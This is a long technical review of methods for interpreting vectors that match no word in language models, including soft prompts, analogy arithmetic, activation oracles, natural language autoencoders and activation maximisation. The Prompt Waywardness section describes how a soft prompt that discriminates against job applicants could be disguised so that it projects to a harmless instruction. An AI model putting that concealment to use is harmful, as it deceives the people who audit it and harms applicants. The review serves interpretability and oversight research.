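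These questions all ask for one of two contrasting answers, and Backour kept only word pairs for which the models answered clearly when given each word alone. Two similar words might blend better. But the boundary between "lava" and "fridge" appears in the model's inner vectors as well as in the text it writes, so choosing the most likely token cannot fully explain mwatkins's sharp switches.

### Reasoning with mixtures of tokens

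A model that reasons before answering normally writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, choosing one token at a time. *Soft Thinking* (2025) proposed instead feeding the model an average of the token vectors at each step, weighted by the probability that the model gives each token. The paper reported better accuracy and shorter reasoning in mathematics and coding without further training, and suggested that these averages let a model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel.

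Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, ran the method's published code on three models with 32 billion parameters. These are the average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and coding:

| Model | Likeliest token each time | Random sampling | Soft thinking | Soft thinking with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
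| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain soft thinking did worse than ordinary sampling in all three. To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. They compared the model's next prediction after a mixture with its predictions after the mixture's largest component alone and after the second-largest alone. The prediction after the mixture was nearly identical to the one after the largest component, and usually had little in common with the one after the second-largest.

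Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same similarity but also a reason to discount it. Entropy measures how evenly the weight in a mixture is spread, and the mixtures in QwQ-32B's reasoning had an average entropy of only 0.18, roughly that of two tokens weighted 96 to 4. Even a model that used every component faithfully would treat such a vector much like its largest token.

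More even mixtures are a better test. At steps where the two leading tokens would take the reasoning in different directions, Wu and colleagues set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They then applied the model's output table to the vectors in its inner layers to see which tokens scored highest at each layer. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, but after that the continuation of the more heavily weighted token dominated and the other faded. Backour's colour test also used substantial weights. The collapse is therefore real, but it is harder to see in ordinary soft thinking, where the mixtures are already close to a single token.

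The version with added noise randomly changes the weights before mixing, so the most probable token does not always dominate. It beat ordinary sampling by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Ordinary sampling is also random, so most of the improvement over plain soft thinking probably comes from the randomness, and the mixture may add a small benefit. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason with such mixtures, also cautions that a model cannot use every point among its token vectors equally well.

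Backour shows that feeding mixtures back repeatedly would cause trouble even if every layer preserved them perfectly. Let w be the weight on token A, with the rest on token B, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an equal mixture and 1 for pure A. In the simplest case, with only two tokens and no overall bias towards either, the next mixture is

u_next = tanh(Lu / 2)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. L measures how differently the model would rank the two possible next tokens after A alone and after B alone. When L is above 2, the larger component grows. With L = 4, for example, a 60/40 mixture becomes 69/31, then 82/18, then 93/7. When L is below 2, the mixture evens out instead. With L = 1, the same 60/40 mixture becomes 55/45 and then 52/48, so the model loses track of which token was ahead. In both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, L stayed mostly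 above 2. Softening the feedback lowers L, but it replaces the first problem with the second.

An alternative called Coconut avoids the vocabulary by feeding the vector from the model's last layer straight back as the next input. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it on puzzles with invented words, in which the model has to follow a chain of statements such as "Every dax is a wug" to reach the answer. A pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned to use Coconut scored 99.0 per cent, and its score did not change when they removed the fed-back vectors. The model had learned to find the answer directly from the question. Three other pretrained models lost at most one percentage point without these vectors.

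Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task did depend on the vectors. A two-layer model averaged 96.0 per cent with them and 30.9 per cent without. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the intermediate vectors with the words in the puzzle and found substantial weight on the correct next step and on wrong steps that were possible at that point. The width of the vectors also mattered. A twelve-layer model with about the same number of parameters but narrower vectors scored 72.4 per cent with the fed-back vectors and 70.0 without. A network can therefore learn to keep several possibilities in one vector, but ordinary training on text does not seem to teach this.

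### Vectors trained for one purpose

The other option is to freeze the model's weights and train the vector, as developers do to make a soft prompt for a task. The same procedure can store a particular text. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) reports that Kuratov and colleagues trained a single vector from which a frozen model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens, one at a time. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same effect and tests it on texts in several languages.

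When a model writes token by token, each correct token helps it predict the next, so the vector need not contain everything. Mezentsev and Oseledets removed that help by making the model predict the whole text in a single pass, without using any of its own output. They trained two vectors and gave the model one copy of the first, followed by as many copies of the second as the text required. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of up to 724 tokens from books and fan fiction with at least 99 per cent of the tokens correct. It did about as well on fan fiction published after its training had ended, so it was not simply recalling memorised passages.

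Random words were harder to reproduce, but the limit was still 512 tokens. Such a sequence cannot be predicted from knowledge of English, so the two vectors must have supplied the information. The Pythia models, which are smaller, reached only about 90 tokens of random words. Both vectors were necessary, since average accuracy on two-token texts was 45 per cent when the model received copies of only one. The second vector could be the same for many texts, which suggests that its main role is to help the model decode the first, though sharing it halved the longest natural passage to 362 tokens.

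The trained vectors also have some structure. When Mezentsev and Oseledets started training from different random values, they obtained different vectors for the same text, but these were almost always closer to one another than to the vectors for other texts. Texts that a model had written as continuations of the same passage also had more similar vectors, even after accounting for how similar the texts themselves were. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) builds on this work and suggests that a second model could learn to predict such vectors, which the frozen model would then turn into text.

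Changes disrupt the effect of these vectors more easily than that of the vector for "broccoli". The points on a straight line between two vectors that reproduce the same text do not reproduce it. Mezentsev and Oseledets could connect the two with a slightly curved path, at most 1.2 times as long, along which reconstruction still worked. The vectors that produce a precise effect can therefore form a continuous region, but it is narrow enough that a straight line easily leaves it.

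The way a vector was produced therefore predicts its effect better than its distance from the nearest word does. For random points, the model mostly gives the definition it would give for nothing at all, or one of a few recurring themes. Interpolated points have consistent effects, usually those of the dominant word in the mixture. Trained vectors can have the most exact effects without resembling any word. Activation maximisation also adjusts its input by following gradients, so when it can move word vectors freely, it may well find similar points that strongly affect the model but that nobody can read.

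## Translating an arbitrary vector into words

The simplest way to read an off-vocabulary vector is nearest-word projection, which replaces the vector with the word closest to it. Researchers have long used this method to solve analogy puzzles with word vectors, and those puzzles also show how little we may learn about a vector from its nearest word.

### The nearest word to king − man + woman

To solve "man is to woman as king is to what?", take the vector for "king", subtract the vector for "man" and add the vector for "woman". The sum lands on no word, so the method answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The expected answer is "queen". For a general puzzle, "a is to a* as b is to what?", the method looks for the word closest to

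x = b − a + a*

Most published results depend on a rule that forbids a, a* and b as answers. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested word2vec vectors without this rule on a standard set of 14 kinds of analogy, such as capitals, currencies and plurals. Nearest-word projection of x returned b ("king" in the example) in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent.

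If the difference between two word vectors is added to a third word's vector, it is unsurprising for the word nearest the sum to be that third word. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) gives a cosine of 0.61 between "he" and "she". If both vectors have length 1, their difference has length 0.88. When that difference is added at a right angle to another word's vector of length 1, the sum still has a cosine of 0.75 with that word. Any other word would need a cosine above 0.75 with the sum to be the nearest.

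Excluding the input words raised the average accuracy to 60 per cent, but some of that success had nothing to do with the relation between a and a*. Linzen tried ignoring a and looking for the word closest to a* + b, which scored about 31 per cent. Ignoring both a and a* and simply returning b's nearest neighbour scored about 24 per cent. For plurals this last method reached 70 per cent, and even moving in the opposite direction, b + a − a*, found the right plural 45 per cent of the time. Reversing a puzzle should make no difference if the relation is a consistent direction in the space, yet accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69 to 17 per cent. (Many cities share a state, so no single offset can lead back from the state to the right city.)

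Readers may credit the relation between two words for an answer that merely lies near the input word. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, the top answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" is "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. The same man–woman offset gave the correct plural for 76 per cent of the plural pairs tested. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) had already acknowledged that the closest answer is often the input word itself. Excluding the input words is sensible in a puzzle, where a person would not repeat them either, but *Sentence Analogies* (2020) points out that this rule sharply raises scores and may also bias them. The rule cannot help with an optimised vector, because nobody knows which words to exclude.

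### Points that have no name

Offert calls a point between words a "non-concept", because there are no "intermediate" words and one can describe the point only in terms of words that it is not. He concludes that the solution to an analogy is only another analogy.

Offert uses an example from images to show the harm in naming a non-concept. The researcher Gabriel Goh generated pictures that Yahoo's pornography filter rated as least pornographic. "Not pornography" is defined only by what it excludes, but the pictures showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh thought this was probably because the filter's developers had used such scenes as negative examples. A viewer who took the pictures at face value would mistake a quirk of the training data for the meaning of the category. Readers can make the same mistake when nearest-word projection gives a familiar name to a point that has none.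 Offert advises showing many images instead of one, and the equivalent for words is to list several neighbours.

However, a phrase such as "an aunt or uncle of unspecified sex" may still describe a point that no single word names. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a theoretical reason to expect such points. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and assume that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. Word vectors built from the logarithms of these co-occurrence rates then satisfy the analogy equation exactly. The equation still mostly holds when they add noise and delete most of the possible words from the vocabulary. In this theory, a deleted word's point still represents a definite combination of attributes, which a phrase could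 list. But the theory covers simple word vectors, and a language model may treat a point between two words quite differently, as the abrupt switch from "radio" to "laundry" showed.

### Soft prompts that project to the wrong text

Analogies start from known words and stay close to real ones. Soft prompts are harder to translate, because training can move their vectors anywhere that improves performance. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the nearest words to a soft prompt reveal the task it performs. They hypothesized that for any task and any text, however irrelevant, some soft prompt performs the task almost as well as possible while its nearest words spell out that text.

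To find such prompts, they added a distance penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = task error + γ × (average squared distance between each prompt vector and the matching token of the chosen text)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary soft-prompt training. A very large γ would keep the prompt at the text's vectors and ruin its performance. Khashabi and colleagues found that γ = 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for every task. They started each prompt at the vectors of the chosen text and trained it for 2,000 steps without changing the weights of the language model, GPT-2 Large. To turn a prompt back into text, they replaced each of its vectors with the token whose vector had the highest dot product with it.

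They used five classification tasks and 62 texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the penalty. The last column of the table shows the word overlap between the recovered and chosen texts, with 100 per cent for a complete match.

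| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 classes) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC (type of answer wanted) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3% | 86.1% |

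An overlap of 94 per cent or more generally means one word is wrong. TREC is the exception, possibly because good soft prompts for it are hard to train. One prompt that sorted news stories with 89.2 per cent accuracy projected exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt, which rated film reviews, projected to a line of code that keeps a number within a range.

In some prompts for film reviews, the one word that changed became "terrible", and in one for news topics it became "Category". So the nearest words can include one related to the task, but a reader who did not already know the task would have no reason to trust the related word over the dozen around it.

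Larger models made the mismatch easier to produce. On SST-2, with overlap held above 98 per cent, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest. Longer prompts also made it easier. Overlap stayed below 60 per cent with four tokens, but prompts of 14 tokens or more could match the text almost perfectly with little loss of accuracy.

Khashabi and colleagues also tied prompts to accurate descriptions of their own tasks. These prompts lost 1.6 per cent accuracy on average, about the same as the prompts tied to irrelevant text, which suggests that closeness to the right words didn't help.

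The result occurs because nearest-word projection gives the same name to all of the infinitely many points in the region around a token, and because a soft prompt enters before the first layer, where every layer can amplify small differences between those points. A prompt of 14 vectors in GPT-2 Large has about 18,000 adjustable numbers, so training has many ways to encode a task while keeping each vector in its required region.

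Projecting a soft prompt's vectors to their nearest words does not reveal which task the prompt performs. Prompts for five different tasks can all project to the same line of code, and prompts for one task can project to 62 different texts. Khashabi and colleagues describe how a seller could exploit this with a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that projects to a harmless instruction but discriminates against a minority. They had to train their misleading prompts deliberately, but they note that ordinary soft prompts also project to seemingly irrelevant words, and that different random starts give different prompts for the same task.

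### The same problem in models that handle images

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, repeated the experiment with three models that connect text and pictures: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which draws images from text; OWL-v2, which finds described objects in photographs; and a classifier based on CLIP. They used eight example images to train a new word vector to stand for a visual concept, such as a sombrero. They did this for every combination of 40 concepts, ten starting words, three models and four limits on distance, which produced 4,800 vectors.

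Trabucco and colleagues measured the distance from each starting word to its nearest neighbour in the embedding table, and let the new vector move at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 times that distance. A vector that moves no more than half the distance cannot get closer to another word than to its starting word. Performance stopped improving at 0.5, so the vector did not need to leave the starting word's region to reach a useful solution. An unrelated starting word also worked as well as the right one. Stable Diffusion drew a vase from one vector whose nearest word was "cat".

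Trabucco and colleagues took a vector that started at "strawberry" and had been trained to represent a sombrero, then had Stable Diffusion generate images from it without the later layers of the text encoder. With only the early layers, the model generated strawberries. The image changed only late in the encoder, and the sombrero appeared when all 24 layers were in place.

Trabucco and colleagues also moved vectors from one model to another. The embedding tables of a pair of models share more than 40,000 words, enough to fit a linear map from one table to the other. The map worked well for real words, even those left out of the fitting, and about as well for random points near words. The trained vectors lost much of their performance when mapped. A random point near a word therefore seems to keep most of that word's meaning, whereas a trained vector works by exploiting details of one model.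 They compare the trained vectors to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes optimised to mislead a network, such as the changes to a picture of a school bus that made a classifier label it an ostrich.

### Asking the model to describe a soft prompt

If later layers determine what a vector does, it makes sense to read it after those layers have processed it. Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies an inner vector from one run of a model into another run, where the surrounding text encourages the model to put it into words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, adapted it to soft prompts under the name InSPEcT. It works in four steps:

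1. Run the soft prompt through the model and record the vector at each of its positions at a chosen layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few other tasks, each with a short description and its class labels, and ends in a row of placeholder "x" tokens, one for each position of the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, and at a chosen layer replace the placeholders' vectors with the recorded ones.
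4. Let the model continue the text. If it treats the inserted vectors as another task, it should describe that task in the same format.

Ramati and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the same five tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. They dropped TREC from the results because accuracy and description quality were both low. One soft prompt for film reviews produced an instruction to classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative. A prompt for news topics produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which are the four correct classes.

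They scored each description by the share of class labels it contained and by its word overlap with eight to ten reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every class and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for overlap. Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate during training, and longer prompts produced better descriptions. Both results would be expected if the descriptions reflected something the prompts had learned.

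But both scores compare the description with the task the prompt was trained for, and neither measures how the prompt works. Training adjusts a soft prompt until the model outputs words like "positive" and "negative", so its vectors may push the model towards those words wherever someone inserts them. That could also explain why the labels appear in the descriptions, and the examples in the second prompt would then supply the rest of the sentence. Some fluent descriptions also contain mistakes, such as a "neutral" class for a task with two classes, or "Politics" among the news topics.

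A second experiment came closer to testing behaviour. It used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Certain words in SNLI are known to occur more often with one of the answers, so a model can use them as shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues asked the model which features each soft prompt used, and counted the shortcut words in its replies. When a reply contained such a word, the soft prompt tended to over-predict the matching answer on examples with that word. When it did not, the average bias was about zero. The description therefore predicted an error by the model, which nearest-word projection could not do. This result is still a correlation, and Ramati and colleagues write that a causal test would edit the description, turn it back into a soft prompt and see whether performance changed.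 InSPEcT cannot do this because it only translates from vectors to text.

### Training a model to describe vectors

Patchscopes relies on a model that was never trained to read inserted vectors, but later methods include this training. In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, a task in which a model receives inner vectors from another model, usually a copy of itself, and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on about a million examples in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The examples included questions about hidden instructions given to a chatbot, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded vectors.

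The oracle, as they call the trained model, receives a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question. After its second layer, it adds the vector v to the vector h already at the placeholder:

h' = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This gives every inserted vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept vectors from different sources without adjustment. It also discards the length of v, so two vectors that differ only in length get the same description.

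Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used a simple control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* to show that such describers are easy to overestimate. In earlier tests, describers received only the inner vectors and had to give facts about the subject of a text, such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text but no vectors.

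| Model | Trained describer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The describer could therefore have worked out the text from the vectors and answered from its own general knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text and giving the reconstruction to an ordinary model, which performed comparably to the trained describer on most questions. When they arranged for the describer to know facts that the model producing the vectors did not, the describer often used those facts in its answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also states that text reconstruction makes oracles hard to evaluate.

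One remedy is to ask about something the text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, so reconstructing the prompt could not reveal the word. Their oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle was still usually wrong, and a reader cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one by its wording.

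An off-vocabulary vector chosen by an experimenter has no source text for the describer to reconstruct, which removes one way the description could mislead. The description can still reflect the describer's own knowledge and habits rather than the vector. GPT-J, for example, defined random points much as it defined empty quotation marks. Any describer needs a control like the empty quotation marks, with the vector left out or swapped for another.

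### Checking a description by turning it back into a vector

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check into the training. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is a pair of models. The first turns an inner vector h into a short text, and the second turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, though the pair starts with practice on summaries written by another language model. The measure of success is

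fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average squared distance of h from the mean vector)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a pair that always returned the mean vector would score 0. Scores were 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial practice, and full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models. The descriptions therefore capture much of the vector but miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

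The two models could develop a private code, so a vector could be reconstructed well from a description that is inaccurate when read normally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They could also run the kind of causal test that Ramati and colleagues had wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's inner vector. About half the time, the model then ended its line with the new rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house". In another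 test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of how the model expected its answers to be scored. The model then more often gave an odd number, as the user had asked, instead of the even number that would have earned the reward. This result is harder to explain as a simple push towards particular words, because the edited text did not mention the desired answer.

Individual statements are much less reliable, and the descriptions often make false claims about the text the model has read. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this did not hold in every case, so the reconstruction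 score cannot show whether a particular claim is correct. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a gap in the training that may contribute to these errors. The score compares the reconstruction with one target vector and never with alternatives, so descriptions do not have to rule out other accounts of the same vector.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions do more than restate the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on tasks such as identifying the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model usually did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own inner vectors than when it read the document. However, the describer is a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, and it may be inferring the answer instead of finding it in the vectors.

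All these tests use vectors that a real text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that no text had produced, using analogies such as king − man + woman. They recorded the inner vector for each word in four language models, combined the vectors for 30,176 analogies and gave the results to NLAs trained only on ordinary inner vectors. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the expected answer. The descriptions often included the added words but almost never the subtracted one.

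Linzen's nearest-word method had returned the starting word 93 per cent of the time, whereas the describer did not need that word excluded. The describer might still have detected "king" in the mixture and produced "queen" by association, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested for this. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words contained the answer even more often, in 91 to 95 per cent of cases. And in analogies where the vector for the starting word alone never produced the answer, the combined vector still did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that a trained describer can describe at least some points that match no word. But every one of these analogies has a known word as its answer, so the experiment does not show how well the method would describe one of Offert's non-concepts, for which there is no right word.

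### Finding texts that produce the vector

Another approach looks for texts that produce a similar vector inside the model, instead of describing the vector directly. *InversionView* (2024) trained a model to generate such texts, and a person then worked out what they had in common. If the texts all concerned royal women but came from different countries and centuries, the vector would seem to encode "royal woman" but not country or century. The method had been tried on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and reading the samples was laborious. In *InverseScope*, Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) changed how the generator receives the vector so that fewer samples are wasted, and extended the approach to models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also found that some analogies between whole sentences follow the same arithmetic as word analogies.

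Anyone can check such a text by running it through the original model and measuring how close the resulting vector is to the target. This makes it easy to reject a fluent text whose vector is too far away. A text that passes can still mislead, because the reader has to guess which of its features matter, and when there are only a few similar samples, a feature they share by chance looks essential.

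De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, made the check itself the training goal. Their generator receives a direction v and writes a text x, and its reward is the highest cosine that any position in the text achieves:

s(v, x) = max over positions t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the inner vector of the original model at position t. For evaluation they first subtracted the average inner vector, so that a shared component would not inflate the cosines. On vectors from texts it had not seen, a single sample from the generator averaged 0.80, and the best of 64 averaged 0.87. The closest passage in a collection of 10 million tokens averaged 0.60. The generated texts were also slightly more probable, according to another language model, than the passages the vectors came from.

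The generator also worked with a kind of direction it had not been trained on. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 known concepts, had the generator write eight texts for each, and had another model pick the concept from ten options. The second model was right 95.8 per cent of the time, about as often as with NLA descriptions. With passages from the collection, it was right 61.4 per cent of the time.

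Texts with high scores did not always lead to good explanations. The researchers had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features from the generator's texts. These descriptions matched only 38 per cent of the other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on real passages. Each generated text was a valid example, but the texts were too alike, which made the descriptions too narrow. Any method that rewards the single best match probably has this weakness.

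For 6.5 per cent of the features, none of 64 generated texts produced a response. Features that depend on position or layout were especially difficult, and the generator failed on 29 per cent of those for lists and tables, compared with 0.1 per cent of those for topics. A language model that had seen real examples could write new texts that worked, so suitable texts did exist. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone sometimes contains too little information about the context in which the feature responds. If so, describers that see only the direction should struggle with the same features, and they would be more likely to give a plausible wrong answer than to fail visibly.

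## Activation maximisation without constraints

If a text model's input vectors do not have to match tokens, gradient ascent can adjust them as freely as it adjusts pixels. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues tried this on BERT in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), and called the method feature textualization. Earlier attempts had forced the search to end on real words. Baeumel and colleagues dropped that requirement because the input that activates a neuron most might lie between words or far from all of them.

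### The search on BERT

The search adjusts the 30,522 weights that multiply the embedding table, one for each token, rather than directly adjusting the 768 numbers of a word vector. Normally these weights form a one-hot vector. In feature textualization they can take any value, including negative ones, and need not add up to 1, so they can produce practically any vector. Baeumel and colleagues worked with the weights because BERT adds information about position and sentence membership to each word vector, and they wanted the search to change only the part that represents the word.

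The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target neuron, or a group of neurons.
2. Choose how many token positions to optimise.
3. Fill those positions with random values, and place BERT's usual start and end markers around them as ordinary one-hot vectors.
4. Run the input through BERT, keeping the model's weights and the two markers fixed.
5. Compute the gradient of the target's activation and move the free positions a step in that direction.

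Steps 4 and 5 then repeat. In the experiments on single neurons, Baeumel and colleagues optimised just one position, so the input was a start marker, one free vector and an end marker. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 768 output neurons at that position, 9,216 in total. The researchers randomly picked 77 per layer, or 924 neurons, and ran 5,000 steps for each without any regulariser. The steps had to be unusually large because smaller ones never converged.

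For comparison, they also put every token in the vocabulary in the same position and recorded which one activated each neuron most.

### Strong activations far from any word

| Average over 924 neurons | Optimised input | Most activating word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Cosine with the closest word | 0.124 | 1 |
| Vector length | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The optimised inputs activated their neurons 33 times as strongly as the best real word did. Their vectors were only 1.29 times as long, so length explains little of the difference. The gap was largest in the early layers, because the optimised activations fell by about 1.9 with each layer while the best word's activation hardly changed.

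A cosine of 0.124 is no better than the chance level, which is about 0.15 for BERT. For neurons in the last layer the average rose to only 0.159. (Poerner and colleagues had found an average of 0.24 in a much smaller model.)

For scale, Baeumel and colleagues report that "sofa" has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". About half of the vocabulary has a cosine with "sofa" between 0.1 and 0.2. The closest of the 30,522 words to an optimised vector is therefore about as close to it as an ordinary unrelated word is to "sofa". Unrelated directions have an average cosine of 0, so BERT's words probably share a component that the optimised vectors mostly lack. The words and the optimised vectors also occupy separate areas in a two-dimensional plot, which is consistent with this.

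In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found that soft prompts also lie in regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language. They warned that comparing soft prompts directly with words may be misleading.

The lists of closest words look arbitrary. For one neuron in the first layer, they were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails". The list for a neuron in the last layer was slightly less arbitrary, with "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". For 99.7 per cent of the 924 neurons, all but about three, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most, so nearest-word projection would have identified the wrong word.

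*Language Model Features*, a researcher's web article, describes the same mismatch in the smallest GPT-2. For the first four neurons, trying every token and running gradient descent on the embedding gave different answers. The article also argues that low cosines are not a concern, because cosines shrink as dimensions increase. That is a fair objection to judging 0.124 by everyday standards, but the chance level and the "sofa" comparison already account for BERT's 768 dimensions.

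### Groups of neurons

Neural networks usually spread information over many neurons, so Baeumel and colleagues next tried to recover words from groups of neurons. They chose 100 target words, 80 at random and 20 by hand to include common words. They ran each word through BERT, selected the k neurons that mattered most for it, and searched for an input that maximised the average activation of those neurons.

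They ranked the neurons in two ways. The absolute ranking uses the activation itself. The relative ranking uses

activation for this word / highest activation for any word in the vocabulary

so a neuron ranks highly if few words activate it more than the target does. The relative ranking recovered the target more often at most group sizes:

| Neurons in the group | Target is the closest word | Target is among the 20 closest | Average cosine with the target |
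|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 2% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 48% | 63% | 0.085 |
| 250 | 67% | 75% | 0.207 |
| 450 | 65% | 68% | 0.266 |

The 67 per cent result is strong, since a random choice would hit the target only about once in 30,000 tries. For "crowd", the four closest words were "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". The optimised input's advantage over real words also shrank, and with 450 neurons it activated the group only 1.7 times as strongly as the target word did.

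Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. Ten neurons were clearly too few, but the upper figure has little support. They tested no group larger than 450, and the difference between 67 and 65 per cent accuracy is two words. Under the absolute ranking, accuracy was still rising at 450 neurons, where it reached 53 per cent.

The design is also somewhat circular, because the target word determines which neurons go into the group, and the experiment then checks whether those neurons lead back to the word. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem circular. They accept it because they wanted to know whether the method can produce a word-like input when one is appropriate, and how many neurons that takes. The design is reasonable for the first purpose, because the search receives only the list of neurons, not the word, and could have ended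 on an unreadable vector that activated them even more, as it did for single neurons.

The design gives much weaker evidence about how BERT stores words. A list of 250 neurons out of thousands can single out one word among 30,522 even if none of those neurons is specially connected to it. Baeumel and colleagues also conjecture that when the method missed completely, the chosen group did not encode the word. If complete misses are explained this way while hits still count as successes for the method, the experiment can't show how often the method itself fails.

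Running the same procedure on a BERT with random, untrained weights would be a useful control, as *Language Model Features* shows. Gradient ascent on the first layer of Llama 7B gave a different token for each neuron, including "called" for neuron 2000, and larger Llama models gave the same tokens for the same neurons. An untrained Llama also gave the same tokens, and neurons 0, 1 and 2 gave the entries numbered 0, 1 and 2 in Llama's vocabulary. The results, including the similarity between models that the article treats as surprising, therefore probably come from the way the experiment turned vectors back into tokens, and they reveal little about what Llama had learned.

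### The case for the optimised vector

Baeumel and colleagues call their unregularised inputs "maximally faithful" interpretations of the neurons. They argue that the best word produces only 3 per cent of the activation a neuron can reach, so naming that word leaves out nearly everything the neuron responds to. They conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. On this view, the optimised vector is the correct interpretation of the neuron, and nobody can read it because human vocabulary is limited.

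The best support for this position comes from adversarial examples in images, such as the barely altered school bus that a classifier labelled "ostrich". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such alterations are meaningless. They changed each training image very slightly until a classifier assigned it to some other class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

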